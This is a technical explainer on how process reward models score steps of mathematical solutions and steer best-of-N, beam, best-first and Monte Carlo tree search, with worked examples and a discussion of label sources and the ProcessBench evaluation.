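# Limits of process reward models in guiding search for solutions to mathematical problems

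## How a process reward model steers a search for a solution

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that reads a mathematical problem and a complete or partial solution, and scores each step of the solution. Language models write solutions as a series of short steps, partly at random, so a model given the same problem ten times may produce ten different solutions, with two or three right answers among them. With enough computing time, the model can write many solutions, or many beginnings of solutions, and the PRM's scores can be used to choose among them. The model that writes the steps is the solver, which papers also call the policy or the generator. A verifier is anything that scores or checks the solver's work.

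Trained verifiers come in two kinds. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step based on the problem and the steps before it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained both kinds on top of GPT-4, using about 800,000 human labels of individual steps for the PRM. They used the PRM to rank completed solutions. In guided search, the PRM's scores also determine which partial solutions the solver continues and which it abandons.

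### Solutions as paths in a tree

Researchers usually set up the search as a tree with the problem at its root. Each branch is one step, a piece of text that typically ends at a line break or a blank line. Each point in the tree is a prefix, which is the problem plus the steps written so far. A path ends when the solver states a final answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) and *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) both describe this in reinforcement learning terms, with prefixes as states and steps as actions. The only randomness is in which step the solver writes, because appending a given step to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix.

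A step in this tree can be any string of text, so the search cannot list every possible step the way a chess program can list every legal move. It covers only the steps that the solver writes, perhaps four or twenty for each prefix, and no verifier can pick a good step that is not among them.

What should the score of a prefix measure? Three quantities compete for the role, and they are easy to confuse.

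One is viability. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, define a viable prefix as one that at least one successful full solution begins with. Cinquin and colleagues express much the same idea as a recursion. Let $r(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a finished, correct solution with valid steps, and 0 otherwise. The value of a prefix $s$ is then

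$$v(s) = r(s) + \max_a v(s \oplus a),$$

where $s \oplus a$ is the prefix after adding step $a$. A single correct solution anywhere beneath a prefix is enough to give that prefix the value 1.

Taken literally, a definition of viability based only on the final answer would count almost any botched prefix as viable, because the solution could continue with "that was a mistake, start again" and still end correctly. Experiments therefore test viability by sampling. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, had the solver complete each prefix 4 times for grade-school word problems and 16 times for competition problems, and counted the prefix as viable if any of these rollouts reached the right answer. The result depends on the solver and the number of tries. For example, a prefix from which the solver succeeds one time in twenty passes a 16-rollout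 test only about 56% of the time.

Success probability is a graded version of the same thing. It is the chance that a given solver, continuing from the prefix, reaches the correct answer. Setlur and colleagues write it as $Q^{\pi}$, where the superscript $\pi$ identifies the solver, because a stronger solver has a higher probability of success from the same prefix.

A step is correct if it is mathematically right, whatever happens afterwards. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for models that judge step correctness and call a model that predicts future success a value model. Much of the literature uses "PRM" for both, and what a particular PRM's score means depends on how its developers labelled the training data.

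The two readings differ in ordinary cases. A step that restates the question is correct but does not change the success probability. A correct step may lead to an integral that the solver cannot do, which lowers the success probability. A step with a wrong sign is incorrect, but its success probability is high if the solver nearly always notices the error two lines later.

Success probability is the better score for steering a search, with a qualification. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that it is the best possible score when the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. But if the search collects several finished solutions and then takes a vote, the value of another solution depends on those already collected, and a score computed from one prefix at a time doesn't account for this.

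### Choosing among finished solutions

The simplest procedures do not score partial solutions. Majority voting, for example, samples $N$ complete solutions independently and returns the most common final answer, and it needs no verifier. Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality voting", since the winning answer often has less than half the votes.

Best-of-N samples $N$ complete solutions independently and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. An outcome reward model gives each solution a single score, but a PRM scores each step, so best-of-N with a PRM needs a rule for combining the step scores into one. Four rules are common: take the score of the last step, take the minimum over all steps, multiply the scores, or average them.

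The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores measure. Lightman and colleagues treated each score as the probability that the step is correct, and the product of the scores as the probability that the whole solution is correct. They noted that the product slightly penalizes long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.46 for fifteen. The choice of rule hardly mattered in their tests on 500 competition problems. They tried both the product and the minimum, counting ambiguous steps as either correct or incorrect, and all four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2%.

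If the scores estimate success probability, multiplying them makes little sense, because each score already takes account of everything before it. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last score in that case, and it did clearly better than the product or the minimum for several PRMs of this kind. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also found the last score best, with a PaLM 2 solver and a PRM trained on rollouts. They also used best-of-N weighted, which combines best-of-N with voting by summing the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returning the answer with the largest total.

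When best-of-N ranks solutions by their last score, it does not use scores of unfinished work. When it uses the minimum, product or average of the step scores, a mistaken low score on an early step can still cause it to reject a good solution. Later scores can compensate for the mistake under the product or average, but not under the minimum. Under all of these rules, the solver finishes every solution before the verifier rules any out.

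Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the $N$ solutions is correct. It is the highest accuracy any of these methods can reach, and a perfect verifier would reach it. The gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which the verifier picks a wrong solution even though a correct one is available.

### Steering unfinished solutions

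Voting and best-of-N both waste computation by finishing every solution, even one that goes wrong in its first line. Yu and colleagues say the purpose of search is to avoid this waste by discarding early errors and dropping unpromising paths.

A simple calculation shows how much a solver seemed to gain from having each step checked. Suppose that solutions take ten steps, that each new step keeps a viable prefix viable with probability 0.8, and that the solver never recovers from a bad step. One complete solution is then right about 11% of the time, and eight independent solutions include at least one right answer about 60% of the time. The solver could instead use the same eighty steps to write eight candidates at each of ten stages, with a flawless verifier keeping a viable one each time. A stage fails only if all eight candidates are bad, which happens less than three times in a million,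 so the search succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

Guided search should help most on hard problems, where the solver rarely reaches a right answer unaided, and Snell and colleagues reason similarly. This expectation assumes a flawless verifier, though, and guided search procedures differ in how much they rely on the verifier.

The calculation uses **greedy search**, which samples $K$ next steps from the current prefix, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the solver states an answer. Every decision except the last is based on the score of an unfinished solution, and the search keeps only one prefix at a time.

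**Beam search** keeps several prefixes alive. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes it as two alternating phases, expansion and pruning:

1. From each of the $k$ surviving prefixes, the solver writes $n$ candidate next steps.
2. The verifier scores all $k \times n$ extended prefixes.
3. The search keeps the $k$ best and discards the rest, then returns to the first phase until the solutions are complete or a step limit intervenes.
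4. Among the finished solutions it returns the one with the highest accumulated score. Snell and colleagues use best-of-N weighted at this point instead.

Researchers still routinely use this procedure. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests PRMs with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B as the solver. At each step, the search keeps four prefixes and the solver writes four, eight or twelve continuations of each, so the PRM ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates. Comparing settings across papers requires care because notation and terminology vary. In the steps that Snell and colleagues list, "beam width" is the number of continuations per prefix, and the number of prefixes kept is the total number of candidates divided by the beam width. In other papers, beam width is the number of prefixes kept.

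Joo and Klabjan place beam search between greedy search and best-of-N, both already described. With $N$ candidates in total and a beam width of $w$, each surviving prefix gets about $N/w$ continuations. At $w = 1$, this is greedy search. At $w = N$, each prefix gets one continuation and the search discards nothing along the way, which makes it best-of-N. The search therefore relies more on early scores when the width is smaller.

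Because all candidates are ranked together, the search can also drop a prefix for reasons that have little to do with its latest step. Setlur and colleagues give an example with exact success probabilities. One candidate extends a promising prefix with a step that lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and another extends a weaker prefix with a step that raises its chance by 0.20. Ranking by success probability alone keeps the first candidate and drops the second, along with its prefix, even though only the second candidate's step made progress.

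**Best-first search** lets prefixes grow to different lengths. It keeps a list, called the frontier, of every prefix it has not yet extended. It repeatedly takes the highest-scoring prefix, samples $K$ next steps from it, and adds the results to the list, until it reaches a finished solution. Low-scoring prefixes stay on the list, so the search can in principle return to them. Scores must therefore be comparable across prefixes of different lengths, such as two steps and nine. Classical search theory can guarantee an optimal result when the guiding estimate meets certain conditions; for A\* search, which minimises the cost of a path, the estimate must never exceed the true remaining cost. Nobody can give that guarantee for a learned score. Best-first search depends on the scores of unfinished solutions about as heavily as greedy search does, since those scores alone determine which prefix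 it extends next.

**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) came out of computer Go, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. The version for language models has no opponent, and repeats four phases until the budget runs out:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the search walks down the tree it has built so far, choosing a branch at each point, until it reaches a prefix with no branches yet.
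2. *Expansion.* The solver writes one or more next steps from that prefix, and the search adds them to the tree.
3. *Simulation.* The solver completes a new prefix to a final answer, which is one rollout.
4. *Backpropagation.* The search scores the result and updates the average score and the visit count of every prefix on the path back to the root.

The usual rule for selection, UCT, picks the step $a$ at prefix $s$ that maximises

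$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far after taking step $a$, $N(s)$ counts visits to the prefix, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search took that step, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favors exploration. The second term is larger for branches the search has tried less often. Suppose a prefix has had ten visits, eight to a branch averaging 0.8 and two to a branch averaging 0.5, with $c = 1$. The totals are about 1.34 and 1.57, so the search tries the second branch again despite its lower average.

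How much MCTS relies on the PRM's scores of unfinished solutions depends on which scores it feeds back. Cinquin and colleagues feed back only the scores of finished solutions, so misjudging the beginning of a solution doesn't directly affect the search. Other versions also score intermediate prefixes, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some that add up several such signals. Both forms require a lot of computation because of the rollouts.

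Snell and colleagues also tried **lookahead search**, a form of beam search in which the solver generates up to $k$ further steps from each candidate, and the PRM's score at the end of those steps is used as the candidate's score. With $k = 0$ it is plain beam search. A larger $k$ moves the scoring closer to the final answer, where it should be easier, but multiplies the computation by roughly $k + 1$.

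### A beam search that discards the right answer

Suppose a problem says that a car drives to town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, and asks for its average speed over the whole trip. The answer is 40 km/h, because the car spends twice as long on the slow leg. Suppose also that the solver writes four three-step solutions, A to D, and a PRM gives them the scores in brackets, which are invented for this example.

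| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The average speed is the mean of the two speeds. (0.80) | The speeds add up to 90. (0.70) | Half of 90 is 45 km/h. (0.40) |
| B | The car spends equal time on each leg. (0.65) | In one hour out and one hour back it covers 90 km. (0.60) | 90 km in 2 hours is 45 km/h. (0.35) |
| C | The return is twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. (0.30) | Count 60 twice and 30 once, which gives 150. (0.30) | A third of 150 is 50 km/h. (0.20) |
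| D | Let the road be 60 km long. (0.55) | The car takes 2 hours out and 1 hour back. (0.90) | 120 km in 3 hours is 40 km/h. (0.95) |

Only D has a sound first step. That step introduces a number that is not in the problem, which looks arbitrary, and the PRM ranks it third. This example also assumes that the solver never goes back to correct an error, so D's is the only first step that can lead to a correct solution.

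Beam search with width 2 and two continuations per prefix starts from the same four first steps. It keeps A (0.80) and B (0.65) and discards C and D. The solver then extends A twice and B twice. If the continuations of A score 0.70 and 0.62 and those of B score 0.60 and 0.50, both survivors descend from A. One more round gives four finished solutions, and the search returns the highest-scoring one, 45 km/h, with a score of 0.40. The low score rightly suggests an error, but the search discarded C and D two steps earlier and cannot return to them.

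Best-of-4 uses the very same scores and returns D under every rule:

| | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

The solver writes twelve steps in both procedures, so a lack of computation does not explain why beam search did worse. Majority voting would also have failed here, with two votes for 45. The problem counts as covered by the four independent solutions but not by the four that the beam search finished.

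Yu and colleagues call what happened at the first step a selection failure, meaning that viable prefixes were available but the search discarded them all. Hariri and colleagues state more generally that once a search has pruned every ancestor of a correct solution, no later computation can recover that solution. Pruning is safe only with what they call a sound check, which rejects a prefix only when no continuation of it can be correct. Learned scores generally don't guarantee this.

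The problem was how the prefixes were ranked, not the score of 0.55 itself. Hariri and colleagues observe that, for pruning, the order of competing prefixes often matters more than whether their scores are accurate as probabilities.

A beam of width 3 would have kept D. Joo and Klabjan show that a beam of width $w$ loses all its viable prefixes only when at least $w$ non-viable ones outrank every viable one, and here two did. Best-first search would also have kept D on its list, but could have returned to it only if it had continued after the first finished solution. Longer solutions still carry more risk, because the search must keep a viable prefix at every step. With a 5% risk of a selection failure at each step, the risk over ten steps is about 40%.

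The example is contrived. If the PRM had ranked D first and a wrong prefix second, the solver would have spent half of its next steps on D instead of a quarter, and would have had a second try if it made an arithmetic error on the first.

### Which procedure suits which verifier

Whether guided search is a good idea therefore turns on where the PRM's scores are reliable. Cinquin and colleagues distinguish three cases.

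Suppose the PRM is accurate everywhere, in the sense that it always ranks the possible next steps by their true chance of leading to a correct solution. Then greedy search is the right procedure, and anything more elaborate wastes effort. The one remaining difficulty is that the search cannot list all possible steps and must decide when to stop sampling them. Cinquin and colleagues treat this as a stopping problem. Let $m$ be the best score seen so far at the current prefix, $f$ the unknown score of one more sample, and $c$ the cost of drawing it. The search should draw again as long as

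$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f - m)] > c,$$

that is, as long as the expected improvement exceeds the cost. With scores between 0 and 1, a best score of 0.96 and a cost of 0.05, no further sample can pay for itself. The distribution of $f$ is unknown, so their algorithm estimates it from the scores already drawn at that prefix.

Suppose the PRM is accurate only on finished solutions, and its scores for partial solutions carry no usable information. Cinquin and colleagues call this the worst case that one can still work with. The search should then return the finished solution with the highest score and never prune a partial solution based on its score. Best-of-N with the last-score rule does this, and so does MCTS when it feeds back only the scores of finished solutions. Best-of-N with the minimum or the product fits less well because those rules also use the unreliable early scores.

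A PRM is difficult to use when its early scores are better than chance but it underrates some prefixes that lead to good solutions and overrates some that don't. Ignoring these scores discards information, but following them risks the same failure as in the car problem. Cinquin and colleagues say the right objective for the search is unclear in this case. Beam search that keeps several prefixes is the natural candidate, since a good prefix can survive while it ranks second or third. MCTS is another, because it revisits branches that looked weak and uses the scores of finished solutions to correct early estimates.

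Cinquin and colleagues tested the solver Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and found that the PRM fell between the second and third cases. It was most reliable on finished solutions, while its scores for partial solutions were useful but unreliable. Its scores also tracked correctness less well on problems unlike those in its training data. A PRM that is good enough for beam search on one set of problems may therefore be good only for ranking finished solutions on another.

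## Finding out what the scores were trained to predict

A PRM's score for a prefix estimates the label that its developers' procedure would have given it. The first thing to check about any PRM is therefore where its labels came from. People may have read the steps and labeled them, a solver may have tried to finish the solution from each prefix, or a second language model may have checked the solver's results.

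The training loss is much the same in each case. Let $y_t$ be the label of step $t$, a number from 0 to 1, and let $r_t$ be the PRM's score for it. Training minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t) \,\right].$$

Suppose the training data contains many similar prefixes whose labels average $\bar y$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r = \bar y$, so the best score for these prefixes is their average label. A score of 0.7 from a well-trained PRM then means that about 70% of similar steps were labelled 1, and the labelling method determines what a 1 means.

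### Labels from people

For PRM800K, the dataset of 800,000 step labels, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers a problem, its final answer and a solution written by a single GPT-4-based solver. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step, so the data contains no labels for steps that follow a mistake. A guided search will often have to score partial solutions that already contain one.

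Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong solutions that their PRM at the time rated highly, because these were the most useful for training it, so the solutions are not a random sample. Only 14.2% of them end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. The labels also contain some human error, since labellers needed to agree with the researchers on only 75% of 30 screening questions to join the project.

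A proof checker can replace the human reader, but it introduces its own errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step correct if the line passes. One solution used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but the Lean line named the library lemma in a form that the installed version did not accept, so the sound step received a negative label.

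### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a procedure that needs only problems with known final answers:

1. A solver writes several solutions to each problem.
2. After each step, a solver completes the prefix $N$ times. Wang and colleagues used 8 rollouts from LLemma-7B, a small open mathematics model.
3. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the known one.
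4. The hard label of the step is 1 if any rollout is right and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that are right.

This gave them about 440,000 labelled solutions without anyone judging whether a step was true. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is the probability that the solver used for the rollouts would reach it from there.

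Hard and soft labels have different averages, so they train a PRM to predict different quantities. If the solver succeeds from a prefix with probability $q$, the soft label averages $q$. The hard label averages $1-(1-q)^N$, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes another target from the same kind of rollouts. When outcomes count as 0 or 1, this target is $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-q+q\,e^{\eta}\right)$, with $\eta$ set to 2 for one solver's data and 10 for another's.

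| Success probability $q$ | Average soft label | Average hard label, 8 rollouts | Entropy-regularized target, $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All three targets rise with $q$, so a PRM that predicted any of them perfectly would rank prefixes in the same order. Real PRMs make errors, and with hard labels even small errors can change the ranking. A prefix from which the solver succeeds 30% of the time and one from which it succeeds 90% of the time have hard-label targets only 0.06 apart. This matters little for spotting dead ends, but a search must often choose between two prefixes that can both still lead to a correct solution.

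### Where correctness and success come apart

In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of solutions in which people marked the first faulty step, solutions with a right final answer contain faulty steps more often when the problems are harder. The share is 3.5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 18.8% for the competition problems of MATH. It rises to 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, both olympiad-level sets. A right answer to the hardest problems is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are right.

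Studies comparing rollout labels with human labels report very different rates of agreement. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from four rollouts of a 70-billion-parameter solver agreed with theirs 86% of the time. More rollouts lowered the agreement, because each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer from a bad step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels from seven Qwen2.5 solvers with the human labels on PRM800K's test steps and found only 61–67% agreement. Larger solvers did no better, with the 32-billion-parameter model reaching 63% and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reaching 67%. Agreement was probably lower in this study because the problems were harder and PRM800K's solutions were selected for being wrong but convincing.

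Xie and colleagues trace the disagreement to two causes. A solver may correct a wrong step later, so the wrong step gets a positive label, or it may make a mistake after a correct step, so the correct step gets a negative label. When they used a language model to find rollouts that explicitly corrected the step being labeled, and counted those rollouts as failures, agreement rose to 67–71%.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four small open models to label ProcessBench solutions, with 8 rollouts per step, and compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error marked by people. The labels placed the error too early mainly on problems the model rarely solved. The stronger Qwen model's labels placed it too late mainly on problems the model usually solved, where it could correct the first error and failed only after more had accumulated.

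Xie and colleagues call all of this label noise because they think the correctness of a step should not depend on who continues from it. They are right if the PRM is meant to check reasoning. But if a search needs only the final answer, it is accurate to give a high score to a mistake the solver can repair and a low score to a correct step it cannot build on. The 61–67% agreement therefore reflects both sampling error and real differences between correctness and success probability, and it doesn't show how badly rollout labels would guide a search.

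### What the Qwen team found

Zhang and colleagues, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from each source. They measured how well each PRM located the first error in ProcessBench solutions, and the best-of-8 accuracy when the PRM ranked solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one.

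| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-8 counting only final answers, so that giving faulty reasoning a high score doesn't lower a PRM's result when the answer is right. Their evidence comes from the ProcessBench solutions with right answers and faulty steps. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels found the error in 3.8% of these on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on PRM800K.

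The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and all three PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The rollout and judge rows use the same solutions, but the human labels cover fewer solutions, written by a different solver, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human labelling. It does show that a developer who picks a PRM by its best-of-N accuracy may pick the one worst at finding errors.

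Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a solution PRMs give their lowest score. For four open PRMs, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. These models had become much like outcome reward models, scoring the answer more than the reasoning. Such a PRM may rank finished solutions well but be of little use for scoring a solution that has only two steps so far.

The Qwen team's remedy was a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the rollout labels and a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on them matched the one trained on the judge's labels and clearly outperformed the one trained on all the rollout labels. The team used the same filter for the PRM they released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.5 on ProcessBench.

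The filter has a drawback for search. It removes the solutions where correctness and success probability differ, which are those in which a solver repaired a mistake or kept failing after a correct step. The released PRM has therefore had little training on how to score them. Zhang and colleagues found that greedy search with their larger PRM gained almost nothing over best-of-8 with an outcome reward model. They suggest that value models, which predict future success, would suit search better.

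### How noisy a rollout label is

Even when success probability is the right target, eight rollouts measure it poorly. The standard error of a soft label from $N$ rollouts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}},$$

which for $q = 0.5$ and $N = 8$ is about 0.18. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 rollouts. Take two prefixes with true success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. With eight rollouts each, the worse prefix gets the higher label about 25% of the time, and the two tie another 18% of the time.

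Much of this noise averages out in training, because the PRM fits many similar prefixes at once and soft labels are right on average. The developer must decide how to divide a fixed number of rollouts between labelling more prefixes and labelling each one more accurately. Setlur and colleagues found it best to cover more solutions when the total number of rollouts is small, and to run more rollouts per prefix when it is large. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varies the number by prefix, starting with 6 rollouts and continuing, up to 32, only while the estimate remains uncertain.

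With eight rollouts, hard labels are noisiest for prefixes with a success probability of about 0.08, which are equally likely to get a 0 or a 1. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of problems that combine text and images, found that steps labelled positive on the strength of very few successes behave like mislabelled negatives and harm training. However, when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for a positive label step by step from one success in eight to seven in eight, performance fell on both of their tests. These findings can both hold because a single success in eight may mean a bad step and a lucky rollout, or a good step on a hard problem, and a higher threshold labels those good steps as negative.

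### Scoring progress instead

Setlur and colleagues argue that a PRM for search should reward progress, meaning the change in success probability that a step brings about. For a step $a_t$ taken at prefix $s_t$, progress is

$$A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The solver $\mu$ that measures progress, which they call the prover, can differ from the solver $\pi$ that runs the search. They rank candidates by $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

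Suppose the two steps in their example, one losing 0.05 and the other gaining 0.20, lead to success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50. If the same solver measures both terms, any $\alpha$ above 0.2 ranks the second candidate first. With exact probabilities and only one completion left to draw, that would be a mistake, because the first candidate is more likely to succeed. The argument for rewarding progress is that a beam search keeps several prefixes and has several steps left, so it has room for a weaker prefix that is improving.

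The choice of prover matters because a prover that succeeds from every step, or from none, can't be used to measure progress. Suppose the searching solver has a 0.3 probability of success after one candidate step and 0.1 after another, a gap of 0.20. A prover that makes four attempts, and succeeds if any is correct, has probabilities of 0.76 and 0.34, which widens the gap to 0.42. With 32 attempts, both probabilities are above 0.96 and the gap is 0.03. Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts worked better than two or 32 for a Gemma 2B solver on MATH problems. For their 27B solver, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself.

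They report that beam search with this combined score was about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search on success probability alone for the 9B solver, and had higher coverage. However, the combined score adds both a progress term and information about the prefix from a second solver, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Progress is also harder to measure. It is the difference between two estimates, so with eight rollouts for each and success probabilities near 0.5, its standard error is about 0.25. The gain of 0.20 in the example is smaller than that, so a single label can't reliably show it, and a PRM can learn to predict such gains only from many similar steps.

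### When a different solver made the labels

Any PRM trained on rollouts predicts the success of the solver that made them. People often use it to steer another solver. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two resulting sources of error before proposing a correction for both. Let $r(c)$ be the PRM's score for prefix $c$, let $q_{\text{label}}(c)$ be the success probability of the solver that made the labels, and let $q_{\text{search}}(c)$ be that of the solver now searching. The error that matters to the search is $r(c) - q_{\text{search}}(c)$. Adding and subtracting $q_{\text{label}}(c)$ gives

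$$r(c) - q_{\text{search}}(c) = \underbrace{r(c) - q_{\text{label}}(c)}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{q_{\text{label}}(c) - q_{\text{search}}(c)}_{\text{solver gap}}.$$

More labels and better training can shrink the prediction error but not the solver gap, which would remain even if the PRM had no prediction error. When the solver that made the labels is the stronger one, the gap is usually positive, so the PRM tends to score prefixes too high.

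Qiao and colleagues observed both errors on mathematical problems with images, using a PRM built on the model InternVL3-8B. With the solver unchanged, the PRM's errors were spread around zero on held-out problems from a source in its training data, and were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. When they measured success with a weaker solver, InternVL2.5-2B, the PRM's scores were too high on average, and more so on the geometry set. This measurement includes both errors, so some of the excess on the geometry set may be prediction error.

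Scores can mislead a search when the solver gap differs between competing prefixes. If every score were too high by the same amount, the order of the prefixes would stay the same and the search would not be misled. Suppose prefix A begins a short argument that needs a clever substitution, and prefix B begins a long but routine calculation.

| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, strong solver | 0.80 | 0.60 |
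| Score from a PRM that is perfect for the strong solver | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Success probability, weak solver | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Solver gap | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The prediction error is zero for both prefixes, but a greedy search with the weak solver keeps A and succeeds 20% of the time, when it would have succeeded 50% of the time from B. With four completions, the chance of at least one correct answer is 59% from A and 94% from B.

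Rescaling the scores cannot fix this. Subtracting the average overestimate of 0.35 leaves A at 0.45 and B at 0.25, and any other adjustment that keeps higher scores higher also keeps A first. Ding and colleagues reduce the influence of the labelling solver's strength by dividing each step's success rate by that solver's success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. Within one problem, this divides A and B by the same number, so A stays ahead unless both reach the cap and tie.

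Human labels don't depend on a particular solver, but they don't help choose between A and B either. If the steps of both are all correct, a PRM trained on correctness should score both near 1, so its scores won't show which one the weak solver can finish. To rank them properly, a PRM needs labels that reflect what the weak solver can do, and the most direct source is the weak solver's own rollouts.

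## Testing the scores on new problems and new solvers

Few people who download a PRM can retrain it on their own solver's rollouts, but before using it to guide a search, they can test it on solutions whose errors people have already located. The test should cover two kinds of change, which can occur together. Under problem shift, the problems differ from those in the PRM's training data. Under solver shift, the steps come from a solver that did not write the training solutions.

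### Finding the first wrong step

The most widely used test is *ProcessBench*, which the Qwen team built from 3,400 solutions to problems in GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Three people with doctoral-level mathematics read each one alongside a reference solution and marked the earliest wrong step or recorded that there was none. If they disagreed, up to two more people read it, and the team dropped the solution unless three readers agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The readers marked only the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are wrong when they can follow validly from a wrong number.

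A PRM produces scores, so the tester needs a threshold to turn them into a verdict. The first step that scores below the threshold counts as the predicted error, and if no step does, the prediction is that the solution is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* sets the threshold at 0.5. Applied to the four solutions of the car problem, with the invented scores from before, that gives:

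| | Scores | First score below 0.5 | First real error | Verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | Step 3 | Step 1 | No |
| B | 0.65, 0.60, 0.35 | Step 3 | Step 1 | No |
| C | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | Step 1 | Step 1 | Yes |
| D | 0.55, 0.90, 0.95 | None | None | Yes |

Let $a_e$ be the accuracy on solutions with an error and $a_c$ the accuracy on solutions without one. Here $a_e = 1/3$ and $a_c = 1$. The ProcessBench score, also called F1, is then

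$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c} = \frac{2 \times \tfrac13 \times 1}{\tfrac13 + 1} = 0.5,$$

which papers report as 50. This PRM does give a low score somewhere in A, B and C and nowhere in D, so it would get full marks on a test that asked only whether a solution contains an error. It loses half its F1 because it noticed the errors in A and B two steps late, and that same delay ruined the beam search.

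F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it can never exceed twice the smaller one. A PRM that approves every step has $a_e = 0$ and $a_c = 1$, so its F1 is zero. Its plain accuracy on the GSM8K part of the benchmark would still be 48%, because 193 of the 400 solutions are correct. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model that the Qwen team prompted to check solutions, comes close to this extreme on Omni-MATH. It accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions and located the error in 0.9% of the faulty ones, which gives an F1 of 1.8.

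F1 is an imperfect measure of how well a PRM will guide a search. If a PRM predicts the probability that the solver will succeed, F1 penalises it for giving a high score to a mistake the solver usually corrects. A PRM can also have a high F1 but guide a search badly, because the benchmark compares each step's score with a fixed threshold, while a search compares the scores of competing steps, even when all of them are correct.

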